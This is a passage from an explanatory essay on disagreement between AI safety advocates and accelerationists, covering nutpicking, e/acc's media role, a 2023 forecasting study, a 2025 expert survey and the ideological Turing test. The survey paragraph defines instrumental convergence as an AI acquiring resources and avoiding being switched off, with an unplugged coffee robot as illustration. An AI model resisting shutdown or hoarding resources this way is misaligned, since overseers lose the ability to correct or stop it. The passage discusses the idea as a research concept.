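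Critics also gain by choosing the most extreme opponent. One reply to Grace used the word "nutpicked" for this. The extreme member's words are quoted accurately but wrongly attributed to the whole group. The acronym TESCREAL invites a similar mistake by letting a critic attribute one movement's views to another, and so did readings of Musk's "bootloader" post as a plan to replace humanity. Grace thought e/acc was almost designed for this treatment, because a movement that annoys people makes a memorable villain. That keeps its opponents talking about it and attracts people who enjoy being the villain.

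Journalists covering AI safety need someone to speak for the other side. Grace had been discussing a planned documentary whose makers wanted an e/acc voice, and *The AI Doc* had already given Verdon a lot of screen time. She suspected that the most important opponent of AI safety is an ordinary OpenAI employee who has heard of the risk but hasn't got round to thinking about it. That employee would be dull to interview, but viewers who see Verdon instead may conclude that people who want AI quickly are inspired by thermodynamics, when most of those people probably just expect better medicine and higher incomes.

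### Do the camps understand each other?

If misunderstanding caused most of the disagreement, long and careful discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested this in 2023 with 22 people. Half were worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments and looking for questions whose answers might change their minds.

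By the end, the worried group put the chance of an extinction-scale AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer, and one of the best they found would narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by about one. Twenty-two volunteers can't represent everyone in the dispute, but they had far more time to understand each other than people arguing on X have, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

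In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by the researcher Severin Field, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The experts who worried least tended to know least about such ideas. This doesn't prove that learning the ideas makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Someone who has never met the technical term can also understand that a robot can't fetch coffee once it is unplugged.

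Neither study directly measured whether each side can describe the other. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a test that would, which he calls the ideological Turing test. A safety advocate would write the case for acceleration, and accelerationists would try to tell it from essays by their own side. If they could do no better than guessing, the writer would have understood them. A steelman doesn't have to pass this test. In one online exchange, a writer made an AI optimist's case in order to rebut it and deliberately called it a straw man, arguing that an opponent's version deserves little trust whether it is called a straw man or a steelman. A reader replied that the case's first sentence, which said AI would clearly soon surpass humanity "in every way", was needlessly hard for a real optimist to accept.

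The 22 forecasters were closer to agreement on a broader question than in their headline numbers. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, very low wellbeing or a large fall in population within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.
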